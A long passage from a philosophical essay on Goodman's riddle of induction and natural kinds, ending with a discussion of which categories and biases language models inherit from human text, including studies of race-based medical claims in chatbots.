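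In the same book, Goodman maintains that induction with the wrong categories is "not merely awkward but wrong", whether or not the prediction comes true. That is plausible for someone who bets on grue and happens to win. But Goodman's rule, as written, implies that the naturalist who predicts correctly from "mammal" has made the same kind of error.

### Why the replies do not help the naturalist

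Most of Goodman's replies do not apply to this case. "Mammal" is a new grouping, so there is no older predicate for the same animals whose record it could share, and the two hypotheses do conflict. Inherited entrenchment does not help "mammal" either. "Mammal" could inherit entrenchment from "class of animals", which naturalists had used often, but this counts only when neither predicate has much more earned entrenchment than the other, and "fish" had far more than "mammal". Even if it did count, "fish" could inherit from "class of animals" too.

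Overhypotheses come closest to how the naturalist would actually reason. One candidate is "animals that suckle their young are alike in their internal anatomy". Dissections of dogs, sheep and horses would support it, and it would in turn support the hypothesis about mammals. But Goodman used overhypotheses only to grade hypotheses that had survived the overriding rule, so the hypothesis about mammals is eliminated before this evidence can count for it. Related evidence can at most lower the standing of the hypothesis about fish. The naturalist would then have less reason to make the wrong prediction, but Goodman's rules still wouldn't allow the right one.

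The trouble arises because the rule removes hypotheses before it weighs related evidence. Reversing the order could give the right answer, but the rule would be harder to apply, and it would need some way to stop people from restoring the grue hypothesis with an equally artificial overhypothesis. The difficulty matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who adjust rules and judgments to each other also have to keep the rules coherent and not too complicated to use.

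Eventually somebody examines a whale's blood under a microscope, and that one whale is enough to correct the prediction. The red cells have no nuclei, so the hypothesis about fish has a counterexample and can no longer override other hypotheses. The hypothesis about mammals gains a favourable case and becomes projectible.

It does not correct the next one, just as one jadeite carving did not stop the collector from generalising about jade. Suppose the naturalist turns to lower jaws, which have a single bone on each side in mammals and several in fish. "Fish" has still been in use for centuries, so the rule again favours the wrong answer.

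### Whether failure costs a predicate anything

The failed prediction about blood does not count against "fish", just as the failed prediction about density did not count against "jade". Goodman's definitions do not subtract failures from a predicate's record.

A predicate can lose its advantage indirectly, if people stop projecting it while its rival builds up a record. Suppose, using invented figures, that people have projected "fish", in the old sense, 1,000 times and now give it up completely, while naturalists begin to project "mammal" twenty times a year. Goodman gave no threshold for when one predicate is much better entrenched than another, so suppose also that it must have been projected more than twice as many times. "Fish" would then keep its advantage for 25 years, until "mammal" reached 500 projections.

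Subtracting the failures from the score would make little difference. If ten of the 1,000 projections had failed, "fish" would keep a score of 990 and lose its advantage only three months sooner. Most predictions about fish were about species such as cod and herring, and these went well. The category failed mainly for whales. Any rule that gives a predicate one overall score, whether it counts uses or successes, will miss a failure confined to a small part of the category.

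Narrowing "fish" to exclude whales raises a further difficulty, because entrenchment belongs to the class and not to the word. Strictly, the long record of "fish" stayed with the class that included whales, and the narrower class had to start a new one. This may not matter much in practice, since the narrower class could inherit some entrenchment and would usually agree with the old one anyway. But it is odd that a category should lose its record by being corrected when it would not lose it after a string of false predictions.

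### Goodman's later answer

Goodman said more about change in his later work. In 1978 he wrote that habit is a main factor in projectibility, but that there must be "leeway for progress", so that people can introduce new groupings that mark connections and distinctions that have become important. In his view, inquiry and invention modify the inertia of old habits, and well-established background principles in turn restrain inquiry and invention. He also thought the relevant categories could vary with a person's purpose.

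The naturalist would welcome all of this. Linnaeus's class of mammals was such an invention, and it drew attention to a connection between whales and cattle that the old category had obscured. Carvalho also observes that treating whales as fish suits a fisherman, since the two live in the same waters, while a biologist studying how whales reproduce or how their organs work needs a different grouping. If each purpose had its own record, the fishermen's predictions about where to find their catch would no longer count in a dispute about blood.

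That would reduce the advantage of "fish" without removing it, because people had also made predictions about the gills, eggs and cold blood of fish. But the written rule uses one record for all purposes, and it has no step that lets a good new category outrank an entrenched one. Goodman called the task of writing rules that take account of these factors "difficult and intricate" and described his own answer as tentative.

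He was clearer about how a new categorisation should win acceptance. Because categories are neither true nor false, a supporter of a new one can't prove it true and has to show what it can do, for example by pointing out parallels and clearing up confusions. Goodman described this as "less like arguing than selling", which is a fair description of much scientific persuasion. But if Linnaeus made a good case for "mammal", its strength did not depend on how often anyone had projected the word.

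The conservatism objection therefore succeeds against the theory Goodman wrote down, but more narrowly than the slogan "old beats new" suggests. The theory allows new predicates that have no old rival, and a counterexample rules out even the best entrenched hypothesis. The theory goes wrong when a new category cuts across an old one, related evidence already favours the new one, and nobody has yet examined a case where the two give different results. Scientists are often in that position just before they change their minds, so this failure is serious. Goodman's broader view, that invention modifies habit, escapes the objection mainly because it does not specify when invention should override habit.

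### Whether anyone can do without entrenchment

Goodman's defenders also argue from the purpose of his theory, which was to define "valid induction". A definition of an expression already in use has to fit that use. Carvalho argues that this makes entrenchment indispensable, because the definition must cover roughly the inferences that people already accept, and a description of past practice provides the information needed to separate projectible predicates from the rest. Someone who dropped past practice altogether would no longer be defining the same thing.

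Goodman allowed a definition to depart from ordinary usage, which is often ambiguous or unsuited to science, to be more precise or theoretically useful. Carvalho compares this with the way biologists removed whales from "fish". A definition of valid induction may likewise reject a few inferences that people used to accept and admit a few that they used to reject. It may not do so on a large scale, because Goodman's approach rules out from the start the possibility that people have been wrong about nearly all their inductions.

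Carvalho also proposes a way for predicates to gain or lose standing without waiting for a record of use. Suppose psychologists found that many well entrenched predicates owed their success to some common feature of human thinking. A new predicate that engaged the same feature from its first uses could then count as equally projectible. If another feature regularly led people to reject predicates, an old predicate that engaged it but became entrenched in unusual circumstances could lose its standing. Scientific findings could then correct the count of past projections, which would still be the starting point.

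For whales, the correction would probably favour the wrong category. People grouped whales with fish because they have fins and live in the sea, and grouping animals by shape and habitat comes naturally. Hardly anyone would group a whale with a mouse at first sight, as "mammal" does. A psychological test based on what people find easy to project might well give "fish" an even larger advantage. The test would need to distinguish habits of thought that lead to good predictions about anatomy from those that don't, which would require psychologists to know something about animals as well as people.

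The argument from existing practice supports giving entrenchment some weight, but not letting it exclude a hypothesis before anyone has considered the related evidence. Carvalho acknowledges that more than one definition can fit the inferences people accept, and Goodman admitted that there were alternatives to his own. A definition that let related evidence count before any hypothesis was removed would agree with his about green emeralds, copper wire and nearly everything else in ordinary life. The two would differ over the whale, where Goodman's definition departs from good practice.

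## Accounts that tie good categories to the world

Goodman let the record of past projections determine which categories are right. Most of his rivals held that some groupings support prediction because their members really are alike, and that human habits are reliable only where they follow those groupings. A *kind* is a grouping whose members are similar enough that people can examine some and expect the rest to be like them. Philosophers call a kind natural if, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), it "reflects the structure of the natural world" and not human interests.

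Tying good categories to the world makes it easy to explain in hindsight why categories change. Naturalists reclassified whales from fish to mammals, for example, because whales have the anatomy of mammals. But nobody has a list of natural kinds to check human categories against, so a useful account also has to describe how people find out which categories are good. Ideally, it would help a naturalist predict what a whale's blood is like before seeing any.

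### Quine: an inborn sense of similarity, later replaced

W.V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that people project "green" because two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even when those two are both grue. This sense of likeness cannot be entirely learned, because a child who learns "yellow" from a few examples must already find some things more alike than others for the examples to help with the next case.

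In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine attributes our sense of similarity to natural selection, to the extent that it fits nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed. An animal that treated poisonous berries as similar to harmless ones would tend to leave fewer descendants.

Quine thought that people revise their inborn groupings as they grow up, and that science eventually sets its own standards. One of his examples was the marsupial mouse, which looks like an ordinary mouse but which zoologists group with the kangaroo, its closer relative. He thought a mature science no longer needs a general notion of similarity. A chemist, for instance, can compare the composition of two samples instead of judging how similar they seem.

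On Quine's account, a new category replaces an old one when a theory supplies a better standard than appearance and so makes predictions more dependable. This fits the history of "fish" well, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between two new categories today, because Quine did not say how to recognise the better standard before the predictions have been tested.

Goodman answered appeals to similarity in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so similarity explains nothing until someone specifies which respects matter. Specifying them requires predicates, and a speaker of the grue language could name something that two grue stones have in common.

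Natural selection can't close this gap either. Ancestors with an inborn tendency to expect green things until 2050 and blue things afterwards would have found the same food, avoided the same snakes and left as many children as everybody else. Selection can remove only habits that have already led to different behaviour. Quine could accept this, because he used biology to explain why human induction works as well as it does, and did not think biology could guarantee its future success.

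### Boyd: causes that hold properties together

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, begins with a difficulty in the work of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke thought that nature makes things similar and different but that people decide how to sort them. He also thought that a substance's observable properties depend on its invisible parts. Suppose every sample of a substance examined so far has dissolved in acid. This gives people reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if they have reason to think its invisible parts are similar to those of the earlier samples. If they drew the category's boundary arbitrarily, they have no such reason, and even a guess about the next sample would be groundless.

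Boyd concludes that any category used for prediction or explanation must fit the causes at work in the world. Many such categories have no strict definition. They are clusters of properties that some mechanism usually keeps together, which Boyd calls *homeostatic property clusters*. For example, the members of a biological species share much of their anatomy and behaviour, partly because they exchange genes by interbreeding. Some individuals lack some of the properties, and populations that are splitting into two species may belong clearly to neither. Boyd does not consider this vagueness a defect, because a sharper definition would misrepresent how species form.

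Not every category has to fit causes in this way. Boyd contrasts "gene", whose definition should contain little convention, with "fish fork", which people can define more or less as they like. Being legally married in New York State is a mixture, because it involves both consent, which matters to psychologists, and conventional rules about which clergy may perform the ceremony.

Boyd's account of projectibility follows from this. A theory is projectible to the extent that it fits the best confirmed background theories, including what they imply about unobservable things, so judgments of projectibility should change when those theories do. A new category can therefore be projectible before it has any track record, if existing knowledge suggests a cause that would hold its members' properties together. An old category loses its projectibility when people learn that no common cause unites its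 members, as they did with jade.

This gives the naturalist a way to reach the right answer about the whale. A warm-blooded animal that breathes air needs a heart, lungs and blood that work together, so someone who knows that whales have warm blood and lungs has a reason to expect the rest of the system to resemble a cow's. The reason is not conclusive, since the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for birds. But it is based on how bodies work and does not depend on how often people have used the word "fish".

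Boyd's clusters do not cover everything scientists treat as a kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the theory neglects many kinds, although it is becoming the received view among philosophers of science. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that being such a cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, and that clusters are better understood as what some natural kinds consist of. Electrons are a plausible exception. They all have the same mass and charge, but physicists know of no mechanism that keeps these properties together in the way that interbreeding maintains a species.

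Goodman would mainly reply that people still have to identify the world's causes in some vocabulary. The background theories that favour "mammal" are written in predicates such as "warm" and "lung", and people whose theories used grue-like predicates would have found that a grue-like hypothesis fitted their theories best. He could add that Boyd explains projectibility by appealing to causes, which already presuppose it. The claim that interbreeding causes the members of a species to be alike is roughly a claim about what would happen if they stopped interbreeding, and Goodman thought that claims of this sort depend on knowing which generalisations are lawlike.

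The reply is strong against anyone who promises a standpoint outside all theories, but weaker against Boyd, who denies that there is one and holds that inductive principles are never justified prior to experience. Boyd can also say that learning how lungs work ought to affect what people predict about blood, a point that Goodman's rule leaves out.

Goodman's view is compatible with these accounts on some points. Mueller (1995), in *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates*, quotes Goodman's suggestion that the entrenchment of classes is "some measure for their genuineness as kinds". But Goodman preferred to speak of relevant kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, explains that Goodman held only that some kinds are relevant for one purpose or another, and that nothing more can be said in general. This leaves room for facts about nature to make those kinds relevant.

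### Kuhn: redrawing many kinds at once

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, fits awkwardly in this group because he denied that science progresses by getting closer to the truth. He belongs here because he described how scientists replace established categories in more detail than Quine or Boyd did.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought that scientists usually work within a shared framework of theories, instruments and model solutions, which they do not try to refute. When a result does not fit, they ignore it or explain it away if they can. A crisis begins only when troublesome results accumulate and scientists lose confidence in the framework. A revolution may follow if a rival framework solves most of the outstanding problems and keeps most of the old one's successes, especially the quantitative ones.

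In his later work, Kuhn saw a revolution as a change in a whole system of classification. Before the Copernican revolution, for example, astronomers used "planet" for the bodies that wander against the fixed stars, which included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Afterward, the Earth was a planet, the Sun was not, and the Moon needed a new category, which later astronomers extended to the satellites of Jupiter. Astronomers could not sensibly have made one of these changes without making the others at the same time.

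Kuhn also proposed a *no-overlap principle*: if two kinds in the same classification share any members, one must wholly contain the other. "Mammal" can sit inside "animal", but it can't sit beside "fish" in the old sense, because both groups would include whales and neither contains the other. To add "mammal" to the existing list, naturalists therefore had to take whales out of "fish" at the same time. Goodman's rule compares the records of the two predicates, whereas on Kuhn's account the choice is between two entire classifications, and the new one can be preferred for how it handles cattle, bats and seals as well as whales.

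Kuhn listed five features that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He did not think these features determine which theory to choose, since scientists can disagree about what counts as simple and how much weight each feature should get. His account therefore explains why good categories are often slow to win acceptance, but it includes no rule for when to switch to them. Goodman could accept nearly all of the account and still object to that omission.

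The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that scientists revise their ideas more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn supposed. Scientists began using the category "radioactive" without first losing confidence in how they classified minerals. Kuhn's account fits new categories in general less well than it fits those that cut across old ones, where Goodman's rule fails.

### Scorzato: simple assumptions and direct measurements

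Goodman's invented languages make simplicity hard to define, even though it looks like a natural way to exclude grue. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, gives an extreme example. Any theory, however complicated, can be reduced to one very short assumption, Ξ = 0, by defining a new quantity Ξ so that this equation is equivalent to the whole theory. If definitions don't count towards a theory's complexity, every theory is therefore equally simple.

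Scorzato's remedy builds on work by the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed in 1990 that natural properties form *convex* regions. A region is convex if everything that lies between two of its members also belongs to it. We can plot emeralds by the wavelength of their colour and the date when they are first examined. A green stone (530 nanometres) first examined in 2045 is grue, and so is a blue one (470 nanometres) first examined in 2065. A third of the way along the line between them is a stone of 510 nanometres first examined in late 2051. Because it is green at that date, it isn't grue. The grue region is therefore not convex, although the green region is.

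Scorzato rejects convexity as a general test of good predicates, because physics relies on concepts that nobody can measure, and because someone could build an absurd theory out of convex properties by adding a long list of exceptions. He applies convexity only to the margin of error of a single direct measurement. For example, a thermometer may show 20 degrees, give or take one, but never "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take one".

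Now suppose a gemologist first examines an emerald at about midnight as 2050 begins, using a clock that may be a minute off. The gemologist measures the colour as green and the time as midnight, each within a small margin of error. In the language of grue, the same result becomes "grue if it was before midnight, otherwise bleen", which is two separate possibilities with nothing between them. The gemologist has therefore measured colour and time and worked out grueness from them. An instrument that detected grue directly, with the same precision, would need new physical laws and at least one new measurable quantity.

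This breaks the symmetry between the two languages. Scorzato counts two formulations as the same theory only if they are logically equivalent and everything measurable in one is measurable in the other with the same precision. A theory's complexity is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. Writing a theory as Ξ = 0 does not usually qualify, since nobody can measure Ξ directly. The grue theory either loses accuracy or needs extra assumptions, so it comes out worse than the green one.

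The resulting rule is to prefer one theory to another if it is at least as simple and as accurate, and clearly better in at least one of these respects. This favors a new category when it lets scientists say as much with fewer assumptions, and counts against an old one as exceptions accumulate. An anatomist who still classed whales as fish would have to add "except whales" to the statements about gills, cold blood, eggs and the heart. Scorzato objects to entrenchment because an old theory patched with many corrections would still be better entrenched than a simple new one.

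Goodman could welcome much of this. Scorzato judges the rule by whether it matches the choices on which scientists broadly agree, which is the kind of test Goodman set himself, and does not promise that simple theories will keep succeeding. He reports no counterexample so far. But nobody can search through every equivalent formulation of a real theory. Scorzato says scientists instead estimate complexity in the scientific language they already have, so inherited vocabulary still influences the result. That influence is much more limited than in Goodman's theory, because a better formulation or a new instrument can correct it.

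### Grue-like predicates whose dates have passed

Another proposal keeps entrenchment but tries to show that "green" became entrenched for good reason. Someone who in 1899 projected a version of "grue" dated 1900 would have expected emeralds first examined from 1900 onwards to be blue, but they turned out green. Predictions made with versions dated 1901, or any year since, would have failed in the same way, so the long record of "green" is more than a linguistic accident.

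The proposal answers the complaint that entrenchment is arbitrary, but it does not rule out "grue" itself. Concluding that the 2050 version will fail because the earlier ones did is another induction, and "grue-like predicates fail if their dates are before 2050 and succeed otherwise" fits the evidence just as well. People who grew up with "grue" could even use the same argument against "green". They would define a predicate for things that are grue if examined before 1900 and bleen otherwise. That predicate failed too, since emeralds examined in 1950 were green and therefore grue. They would define our "green" in the same way, with 2050 as the date, and conclude that it was about to fail.

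This answer works better on ordinary rivals. If a predicate is judged by how well it would have predicted past cases, "mammal" has a record from the start. Naturalists in 1758 could compare how well "mammal" and "fish" would have predicted a whale's lungs, warm blood and milk, and only "mammal" would have succeeded. The relativistic formula for momentum would have tied with the classical one in 1850, which also seems right. Goodman would have had to change his definitions to use this answer, because they count only the projections people actually made.

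### Learning which groupings are uniform

Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a mathematical version of Goodman's overhypotheses in their 2007 paper "Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models". A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. In a *hierarchical* model, the learner does this at several levels at once, so it uses the same observations to learn about particular groups and about what groups of that type are generally like.

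They used it to explain how children learn that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. Linda Smith and colleagues had taught toddlers names for a few invented categories. The objects in each category shared a shape but varied in colour and material. The toddlers then extended new names to objects of the same shape. The model learned the same expectation from similar examples.

The whale example shows how this works, using invented numbers. Suppose a grouping is either reliable, meaning two of its members match on any given anatomical feature 95% of the time, or unreliable, meaning they match only half the time. The naturalist starts by giving each possibility a 50% probability. Each match multiplies the odds that the grouping is reliable by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The naturalist then checks five features: heart chambers, lungs,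 diaphragm, warm blood and live birth.

| | Mammals | Fish, in the old sense |
|---|---|---|
| Animals compared | whale and cow | whale and cod |
| Agreements out of five | 5 | 0 |
| Probability that the grouping is reliable, before | 50% | 50% |
| The same probability, after | 96% | 0.001% |
| Chance that the two agree on a sixth feature | 93% | 50% |

After seeing that a cow's red blood cells have no nuclei, the naturalist should be 93% confident that a whale's have none either, even without examining any whale blood. The cod's blood doesn't help with this prediction. The prediction is correct, because whales' red blood cells do lack nuclei.

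A long record can still give a category a higher starting probability here. If "fish" begins at 99%, the five disagreements reduce it to about 0.1%. If "mammal" begins at 1%, five agreements raise it to 20% and ten raise it to 86%. Evidence can thus overcome an entrenched category's initial advantage, and evidence about one feature carries over to the next, which it did not under Goodman's rule.

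The learner cannot start with no preferences at all. A grouping made up of mammals examined before 2050 and fish examined later would have passed the same five tests, so the learner must already consider it less likely than "mammal". Scorzato makes this objection to Bayesian accounts in general, since their outcome depends on starting probabilities that something else has to supply. The model is therefore a much better answer to the conservatism objection than to the new riddle itself. It can distinguish good ordinary categories from bad ones once something else has excluded the grue-like groupings.

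### What a learner would take over from human text

If Goodman was right, a learner trained on human text inherits the record of past use that makes categories right, so it makes no sense to ask whether that record is mistaken as a whole. His rivals can ask this, and they give different answers.

On Quine's account, the learner would get a mixture. Everyday writing groups things largely by how they look and what people do with them, while textbooks group them by theory, so the same body of text would teach the learner both that a whale is a kind of big fish and that a whale is not a fish. Boyd's account is more encouraging about scientific terms, because scientists have repeatedly adjusted them to fit causes. A learner that took over "gene" would inherit the results of many tests, though it would also pick up categories like "fish fork" that nobody ever needed to test. If Kuhn was right,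 the learner would find pieces of several classifications that do not fit together, often under the same word, as with "planet" before and after Copernicus.

Scorzato points to a less obvious kind of accident, in which past theories influenced the features people thought worth recording. A learner can't regroup things by a feature that nobody recorded. Even if every measurement in the text is accurate, the choice of what to measure could still reflect old categories.

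The argument from past dates gives a reason to check whether a category was ever tested on a case where a rival category would have led to a different prediction. "Fish" was tested this way when anatomists dissected whales. Nearly all jade was nephrite for centuries, so the successful use of "jade" over that time hardly tested the category. The two histories would look much the same in text that recorded only how often people used each word.

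A learner of the kind that Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum described could do more than copy these habits. It could infer from reported observations which groupings are uniform, and so rely less on a category that most of the people who wrote its training text trusted. To do this, it would need text that reports failed predictions as well as successful ones, in enough detail to show which members of the category caused the failures.

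## What language models take over from human text

A language model could take over three different things from the people who wrote its training text:

- *Vocabulary*: the words people use and the things they apply them to.
- *Habits of prediction*: the tendency to expect that what is true of some members of a category will be true of the rest.
- *The record of correction*: what people have written about categories that failed, and about what replaced them.

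A model's *inherited categories* are the groupings it learns from human text, along with the habits of using them to make predictions. The vocabulary does little harm by itself, since a mineralogist can talk to a jeweller about jade without expecting every piece to have the same density. The objection that inherited categories make AI systems too conservative applies to the habits. How far it applies depends on how well the text records people's corrections, because a model that learned both a bad habit and the reasons people gave it up might predict as well as the mineralogist does.

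### How training passes them on

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how pretraining works. The model processes a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the following quantity, called the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

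−log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token the writer used, whether or not the writer was right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the training text contains a hundred sentences stating the density of jade. Seventy give 2.95, the figure for nephrite, and thirty give 3.33, the figure for jadeite. A model that ignored everything else in these sentences would do best by giving nephrite's figure a probability of 70% and jadeite's 30%, for an average loss of 0.61 (treating each figure as one token and using natural logarithms). It would have inherited the habit of treating jade as one thing. But most writers leave clues to which mineral they mean, such as "Burmese" or "sodium", and a model that uses these clues can bring its loss close to zero. Next-word training therefore favours learning the difference between the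 two minerals, at least where writers leave such clues.

Models learn human vocabulary because they could not predict human text without it. They can also learn human habits of prediction from guidebooks, case reports and arguments in which writers generalize from a few cases. Their training text also includes a record of what people have corrected, in textbooks, retractions and encyclopedia entries.

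Jade should be an easy case. Shops often call both stones jade, but almost any reference work explains that the name covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, so a model asked for the density of jade should give two figures. A harder test would put the model in the collector's position by giving it the refractive indices of twenty pieces of jade, all nephrite but not identified as such, and asking it to predict the next one. A model with only the habit would answer 1.61, while one that also drew on the record of correction would add that a piece of jadeite would be nearer 1.66.

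For Goodman, a word's entrenchment depends on how often people have used it to make predictions. Training text does not record this in any simple form, because a word can appear often without being used that way. Philosophers have printed "grue" many thousands of times since the 1950s, but hardly anyone has used it to predict the colour of a stone. A model that merely favoured common words would therefore not be following Goodman's rule.

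No one can work out a model's habits from the loss alone. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that, because developers pretrained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Post-training optimises the model for other things, and a training goal doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Experiments are needed to find out whether models take over human habits of prediction.

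### Whether models predict along human categories

Psychologists study these habits in people through *property induction*. They tell someone that robins have an unfamiliar property, such as a certain hormone, and ask how likely sparrows or tigers are to have it too. People usually judge that sparrows are more likely to have it than tigers.

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, gave a version of this test to three models of an older type, which learn by filling in missing words. They first trained each model to classify sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. Then they adjusted it until it also classified a sentence about a nonsense property as true, for example that robins can "dax". They measured how probable the model then rated the same claim about other animals. They ran 2,400 trials per model, using eight nonsense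 properties and six categories, including birds, mammals and fish. All three models extended the new property more strongly to animals within the category than to those outside it, even when the model represented the outside animals as similar.

Part of this could have come from the first round of training, in which animals of the same category tended to share properties. So Misra and colleagues ran further trials with six animals, including the whale and the dolphin, that share more listed properties with another category than with their own. On average, the models still extended the nonsense properties within the animal's own category, for example from the whale to other mammals. These models seem to have taken over the zoologists' corrected grouping, although whales share more obvious features with fish than with other mammals.

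Newer models behave similarly. *Latent Taxonomies* found the same tendency in models trained only to predict the next word. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, found that Google's Gemini names colours much as English speakers do. They also found that when models repeatedly relearn random, made-up colour labels, the labels drift towards human-like categories.

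Robins are like sparrows, so a learner with no human habits might expect the same things of both. To find out whether models also inherit human mistakes, researchers need to test them on categories that lead to bad inferences. Medicine has several, and most of the research concerns race.

### Race in medical answers

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the first widely used equation, published in 1999, included race. Its developers justified this by claiming that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". The equation raised the estimate for every Black patient, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. In 2021 American kidney specialists recommended a new equation without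 race.

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested whether chatbots repeated this claim and others like it. They put nine questions, five times each, to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, and so collected 45 answers from each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements. All four chatbots made such claims, though often in only some of the five runs. The results varied by subject:

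| Subject | Answers in 2023 | Correction in print by then |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | All four failed on some questions | New equation in 2021 |
| Lung capacity | All four failed, but only when the question mentioned race | Professional statement in 2023 |
| Skin thickness | All four described differences that do not exist | Caliper measurements in 2000 |
| Brain size | All four correctly denied any difference | Decades of well-known criticism |

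The chatbots did best where the correction was most prominent. GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021, the month in which the new kidney equation appeared, so the model had almost no chance to learn about it. The study of skin thickness was much older, but few people outside dermatology had any reason to write about it. Omiye and colleagues suggest that the chatbots did better on notorious subjects because human reviewers had corrected those answers during post-training. Both explanations fit the results, but the companies did not publish enough about their training to decide between them.

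*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* also found racial bias in answers about kidney function. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this bias in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or White), and asked three models from 2023 and 2024 to estimate each patient's kidney function. Then they fitted an equation of the standard form to the answers. One term in the equation is the factor by which a model in effect multiplies its estimate if the patient is Black. This factor would be 1 if race made no difference.

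The size of this number can affect when a patient starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant, which in the United States can begin once their estimate falls to 20. The last column below shows the result for a Black patient whose age, sex and creatinine would give a White patient an estimate of 18.

| | Multiplier for Black patients | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equation of 2009, now abandoned | 1.159 | 20.9 |
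| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 adjusted for race almost exactly as the old equation did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusted more than GPT-4, although its training text ran into 2024 and could have included more than two years of writing about the new equation. So access to a correction is not enough to remove an error. Gemini 1.5 Pro presumably learned from much of the same medical literature but hardly adjusted at all, so learning from that literature does not make the error inevitable. The experiment cannot show whether Google's choice of text or its later training caused this difference.

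These models are now old, and the studies of later ones measured different things. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 descriptions of imaginary American patients with 18 medical conditions. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For 14 of the 18 conditions, o3-mini got the share of at least one racial group wrong by more than 20 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 made errors this large for 16 conditions, and an earlier study had found them for 12 conditions with GPT-4. The newer models mostly exaggerated real differences, for example by describing far too many sarcoidosis patients as Black.

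This is weaker evidence of a false belief than the kidney results. If 60% of people with a disease belong to one group, a model that always describes the most typical patient will choose someone from that group every time, even if it would give the correct figure when asked. Docking and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, they found remarks that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no percentages. A medical student who learned from such cases would still get a distorted picture of who has the disease.

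The most recent study, Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found no such problem. Young and Matthews gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, changing only race and sex, and asked for a pain rating and a decision about opioids. They collected answers to 56 cases in early November 2026, running some models at several settings. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable difference in any of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man. Average pain ratings differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the study, which covered four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

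Fifty of these cases came from Q-Pain, where earlier researchers had found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews conclude that the evidence on bias in pain treatment "tracks model generation". Similarly, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no significant racial differences in the accuracy of GPT-5's diagnoses from text. It reports small ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with 108 comparisons a few would look significant by chance.

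Equal treatment does not prove that the false claims are gone from the models. Young and Matthews did not ask any model about skin thickness or kidney equations, and their panel left out the most capable models of late 2026. But they cite a 2016 study by Hoffman and colleagues in which half of the White medical trainees accepted false claims about how Black and White bodies differ, and those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower than the other trainees did. If current models had absorbed these beliefs in a way that affected their behavior, their pain ratings would probably differ somewhat by race.

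A model also cannot learn a single lesson from medicine's record of corrections, because doctors have not agreed on one. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Many professional societies have reviewed theirs, but two refused to remove race from calculators that estimate the risks of chest surgery and of fractures from osteoporosis, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups. A model has to learn from the literature which predictions failed, much as the collector had to learn which properties nephrite and jadeite share.

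### Whether models improve only when people write something new

The sociologist Harry Collins spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves and found that much of what they know never gets into print. When he showed some of them a professional-looking paper by an outsider, they recognised it as fringe work from its style, its journal and its unknown author. They had learned to make these judgments mostly by talking to colleagues. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that language models have no access to such conversations and can learn a new idea only once people have written enough about it. On this view, when a model seems to have become cleverer, it is usually because human writing has changed or developers have put the right answer in by hand.

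Collins and Thorne's main example is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times out of three. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it still recommended swapping, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's version online.

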